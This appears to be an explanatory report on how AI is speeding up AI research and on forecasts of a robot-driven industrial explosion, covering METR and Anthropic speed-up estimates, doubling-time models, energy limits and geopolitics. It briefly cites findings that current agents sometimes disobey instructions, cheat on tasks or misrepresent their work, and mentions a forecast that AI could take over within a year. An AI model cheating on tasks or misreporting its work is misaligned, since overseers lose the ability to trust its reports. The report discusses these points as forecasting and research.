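Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. That puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario, which reaches this pace in about April 2027. In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

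METR's figure of 1.7 measures overall progress, including the contribution of growing compute, while the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 covers only software, so the two aren't directly comparable. If compute normally provides half of all progress, software would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) gives a similar range for the speedup in software progress, 2 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Cotra calculates that if thinking and experiments matter equally, this speedup requires the researchers themselves to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the required increase might be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

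Such reports deserve some caution. A METR study published in February 2026 found that AI made coding only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic survey two months later, staff estimates averaged 4 times. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

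Anthropic has also reported that the share of its R&D that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This shows how quickly delegation spread, but the share can't be converted into a research speedup. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also helps with the rest, and it may do work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

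### Why this isn't yet a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating while compute stays fixed, but Anthropic's compute has kept growing. Suppose half of the company's old pace of AI progress came from compute growth and half from better software, and that faster software progress has since doubled the total. Software would then account for three quarters of the new pace. If the company's compute stopped growing, progress would immediately fall to about 1.5 times the old pace. Whether it sped up again would depend on r and on how much the lack of additional chips slowed research.

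METR's headline figure also compares average rates over two periods, so it doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. A rising contribution from AI doesn't show this either, because even a steady doubled pace would take more and more help from AI. Ideas would run out faster than before, while the human workforce grew at about its old rate.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for overall progress, whether or not compute stays fixed. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. According to Cotra, the company said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

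Some forecasters expect the speed-up to compound quickly. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff appears earlier, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September, is more cautious. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as Davidson and Eth. They conclude that AI's contribution to research hadn't yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion but was probably approaching it. They expect that by mid-2028, if recent trends continue, AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months.

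They also estimate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation, using figures from Ho and Whitfill, who found an r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If software first doubles in 4.5 months and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The estimate leaves out limits on compute and data. The figures for r are also uncertain, with a 90% range that extends below 1 in two of the three areas.

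The result also depends on an unusually high estimate of how much adding researchers speeds up progress. In the figures behind it, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated effort should make the gain less than double. Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3 implies that the same doubling makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. With that value and the same average r of about 1.4, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about six years. It would also require about 12 orders of magnitude of software progress, slightly more than Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the total possible. An r above 1 therefore doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be.

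### Mathematics as a preview, and the remaining bottlenecks

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions, in 2026. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

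Patel thinks this kind of ability matters even more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a method that works. Many improvements come from persistence and from connecting known ideas. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the model design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier.

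But checking a proof takes little compute, while testing an idea for training a frontier model may require a large experiment. Patel's comparison is therefore strongest for improvements that show up in small tests, and it can't settle the disagreement over whether experiments must get bigger as the largest models do.

Another objection is that the slowest remaining task will limit the pace of research. If a task takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research could never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments, so that each one teaches researchers more. This avoids the tenfold limit only if better choices keep producing large gains, which is the same assumption about research taste that supports their higher multipliers.

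Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have argued that AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate it only after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to automate research early, partly because companies have a strong incentive to automate it first. The rapid spread of AI through coding and research at Anthropic supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's view of the order, although it doesn't show that AI can do the whole job of a researcher.

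Current systems still need human help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, citing research on the reliability of AI agents by Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, among others. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. A shortage of data could also slow progress, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. In AI research, agents can make up for some of the shortage by testing their own changes and learning from the results, but in fields such as biology they may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

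## How robots and factories could multiply

Even a large software intelligence explosion would leave people running the mines, power stations and factories. An industrial explosion starts once machines can do that work too, including building more machines.

The term "industrial explosion" appears to date from March 2025, when William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse used it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Two months later, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) worked out its stages and speeds in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. The idea is older than the term. An earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, covers doubling times and the objections to them. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the FOOM debate, published an estimate in 2001. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Damon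 Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, lists Hanson's estimate among those that roughly match Binder's own result, a doubling of the economy in about a year.

In a full-stack intelligence explosion, robots and factories matter because they make chips. An industrial explosion is growth in physical production as a whole, including steel, houses and weapons.

### Why it would start later

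Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work after cognitive work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. They also expect the industrial loop to run more slowly than the software loop at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Robots also take longer to copy than software. Even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, a company would need years to make millions of them. By their count, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by May 2025.

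Robots are limited mainly by how well they are controlled. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", yet a surgical robot with a human operator can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. Better AI could close that gap. The machines are already fairly cheap. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

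### Three stages

In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI can follow what they do, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. They estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. They attribute a factor of 2 to bringing all workers up to the level of the best, a factor of 3 to running all firms as well as the top ones, and another factor of 2 to office workers moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

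The factor of 3 looks high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder cites data showing that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets only about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant does. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between strong and weak plants, because the rest reflects things like location and measurement error. The tenfold estimate also leaves out the extra machines that twice as many manual workers would need.

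The second stage begins when robots replace the workers. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so a large set of factories can reproduce as a whole even if no single robot can copy itself. Humanoid robots would be useful early on, since most equipment suits human bodies, but specialised machines would later be more efficient.

In the third stage, machines get smaller. Small things, such as bacteria, can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their size through which to take in material. Davidson and Hadshar call the end point nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that can build a very wide range of structures. This is the most speculative stage, and most of the numbers below don't depend on it.

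### How long the first doubling would take

The most recent doubling of the stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double without human labour, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

Davidson and Hadshar first compare what factories produce with what they cost. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could double the stock in a year if all of that value went into new factories and machines. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years. (The note prints both figures in billions, an error that doesn't affect the ratio.) Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen the doubling time. Running day and night would shorten it, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management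 by AI could cut it by a further factor of 2 to 4. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can use existing factories and spread their cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the new factories have to pay for themselves in one year, which makes that part of the cost ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human thinking from the robot's price lowers it to about one.

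Davidson and Hadshar therefore estimate in their main text that the first doubling would take on the order of a year. But their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", after noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years.

Neither method follows the whole supply chain. Factories need mines, power stations and builders, which all need equipment of their own. Binder includes these by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and power, wears out 10 cents of equipment, and needs 60 cents of equipment to produce. That leaves 40 cents for new equipment, so the economy can grow at a rate of two thirds a year and double in about a year. Binder does this calculation for 398 industries at once, adds the cost of robots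 and chips, and finds the mix of industries that grows fastest.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* allows for construction delays and more expensive mining, and gives a doubling time of 9 months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours the factories run. This assumes the economy reinvests everything. Under one standard assumption about how much people would save, the range becomes 1.2 to 2.2 years.

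Today's economy couldn't start at that speed, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the changeover and finds that after full automation, energy output would take about four years to double, then about half as long to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year. For comparison, Epoch AI judged in 2025 that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

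In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 forecasts a shorter timeline, with a robot economy built within months by converting car factories. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a country could have millions of robots long before it doubled its electricity supply.

All these estimates start from the point where machines can do the work, and people disagree most about when that will be. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to exist within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years, because self-driving cars and delivery robots have repeatedly taken longer than people expected. Binder's tables can't resolve this disagreement. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but argues that they are then making a prediction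 about technology, that full automation won't happen.

### How growth could accelerate

Factories, unlike software on a fixed stock of chips, can double without any new ideas. Growth would therefore be exponential even if technology didn't improve, and faster if it did. This is one reason to accept that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, a claim Davidson and MacAskill discuss in Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

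Davidson and Hadshar estimate the acceleration using experience curves, which show how far costs fall as total production grows. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same resources produce twice as many robots, so the growth rate doubles. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of total production. Halving costs took 0.2 doublings for computer chips and as many as 10 for some chemicals. Davidson and Hadshar guess that it will take between 1 and 5 for robots.

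Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings.

| Doublings | Time for each | Total years so far | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 year | 3 | 8-fold |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64-fold |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512-fold |
| 10–12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 | 4,096-fold |
| 28–30 | 17 hours | 6.0 | about a billionfold |

A billionfold expansion takes 30 doublings and about six years, and the first three doublings take half of that time. The starting speed therefore matters much more than the top speed. A first doubling of two years would raise the total to twelve years, while a minimum doubling time of about six weeks would raise it only to about eight.

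Davidson and Hadshar use biology to suggest how fast robots and factories could multiply at most. Fruit flies, which have brains and can carry out fairly complex behaviour, can double their numbers in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an Epoch AI essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho accept this as proof that physical things can double that fast, but call it weak evidence about what AI could build, because rats rely on food their environment already supplies and can't make a steel mill.

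Denain and Ho would rather have researchers pick one technology, state exactly what the AI can do, and estimate how long development would take. The only public example they can think of is Binder's work on energy in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. Binder designs a solar power system that can be copied quickly, with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. The system and the factories that make it could double in ten days to a month, allowing for supply chain delays. The design needs some technology that nobody has yet used at scale, particularly a new type of solar cell.

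### Energy and materials

Sunlight limits growth on Earth, because producing much more energy than the planet receives from the sun would make it too hot to live on. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of incoming sunlight could power 100 trillion humanoids, if each used as much energy as a human body. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings, since it is a billion times as many as manufacturers had made by 2025.

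The rest of the economy has less room to grow than humanoid robots, which start from almost nothing. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, which is only 10 to 13 doublings. On the schedule in the table, an economy that grew in step with its energy use would reach that ceiling while each doubling still took at least three weeks. Doubling times of hours are therefore much less plausible for industry as a whole than for humanoid robots. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that factories or infrastructure could hold everything else back if they get cheaper more slowly than robots do.

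They don't expect raw materials to be a serious limit, because people have always got around shortages by mining better, using less or switching to something else. But people had decades to adapt, because the economy usually grew by only a few percent a year. Binder's check of individual metals is more informative. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. Copper is the hardest case. After a little more than three doublings, the economy would be ten times larger and mines would be working ore with about 0.15% copper, close to the point where extraction could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier.

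Oil would run short even sooner, after roughly a fourfold expansion. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years than to one.

### Construction time and the slowest machine

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder uses a simple model in which new equipment starts work only after a delay L. If the economy would grow at rate k without the delay, its actual growth rate g satisfies

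g = k × e^(−gL)

With a six-month delay, an economy that would otherwise double in about 8 months takes about 12. If its machines became ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall to 25 days without the delay but only to about 95 days with it, so growth would be less than four times as fast. The accelerating schedule above therefore works only if construction times shrink along with costs. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and robots working around the clock might be faster, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set.

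Binder also finds ways to grow faster with existing technology. An automated factory doesn't need offices or driver's cabs. If the economy doubles every year, cheaper machines that wear out sooner are a better choice than machines that last 30 years. Once robot labour is cheap, some production methods from as far back as 1947 become attractive again, because they used more workers and less machinery. Together these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, although the faster estimates assume that permits take no time.

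The type of machine that is slowest to multiply could still limit growth in the others. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggests this could be advanced chips, because they depend on a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could overbuild them, but admits not having studied the question in detail. In Part 4, Binder also says that robots, vehicles and chips might hold back growth more than energy does.

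Some tasks might be impossible to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task, which may be the hardest one.

### Rules, rivals and who would gain

Fast growth also requires demand for the output. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that countries in an arms race could use any amount of production. Binder likewise expects competition to keep reinvestment high and to make regulation hard to sustain. If one country banned the robots, others would grow richer and stronger by allowing them, and a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

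Davidson and Hadshar allow that people might choose not to automate fully or to stop growth at some point. Vasco Grilo, introducing a repost of Moorhouse's podcast episode with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because the tables give an upper limit on how fast an automated economy could grow, and the argument that competition would push countries towards that limit rests on much less data.

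Competition might favour authoritarian states because, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, they can make their people save more and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. Saving more could have a large effect. In an example of Binder's, two countries start at the same size, and either could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the other's production after two years. In their January 2026 discussion, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one. It would first need AI good enough to run the robots, so the answer depends partly on how long the country that won the AI race could keep that AI to itself.
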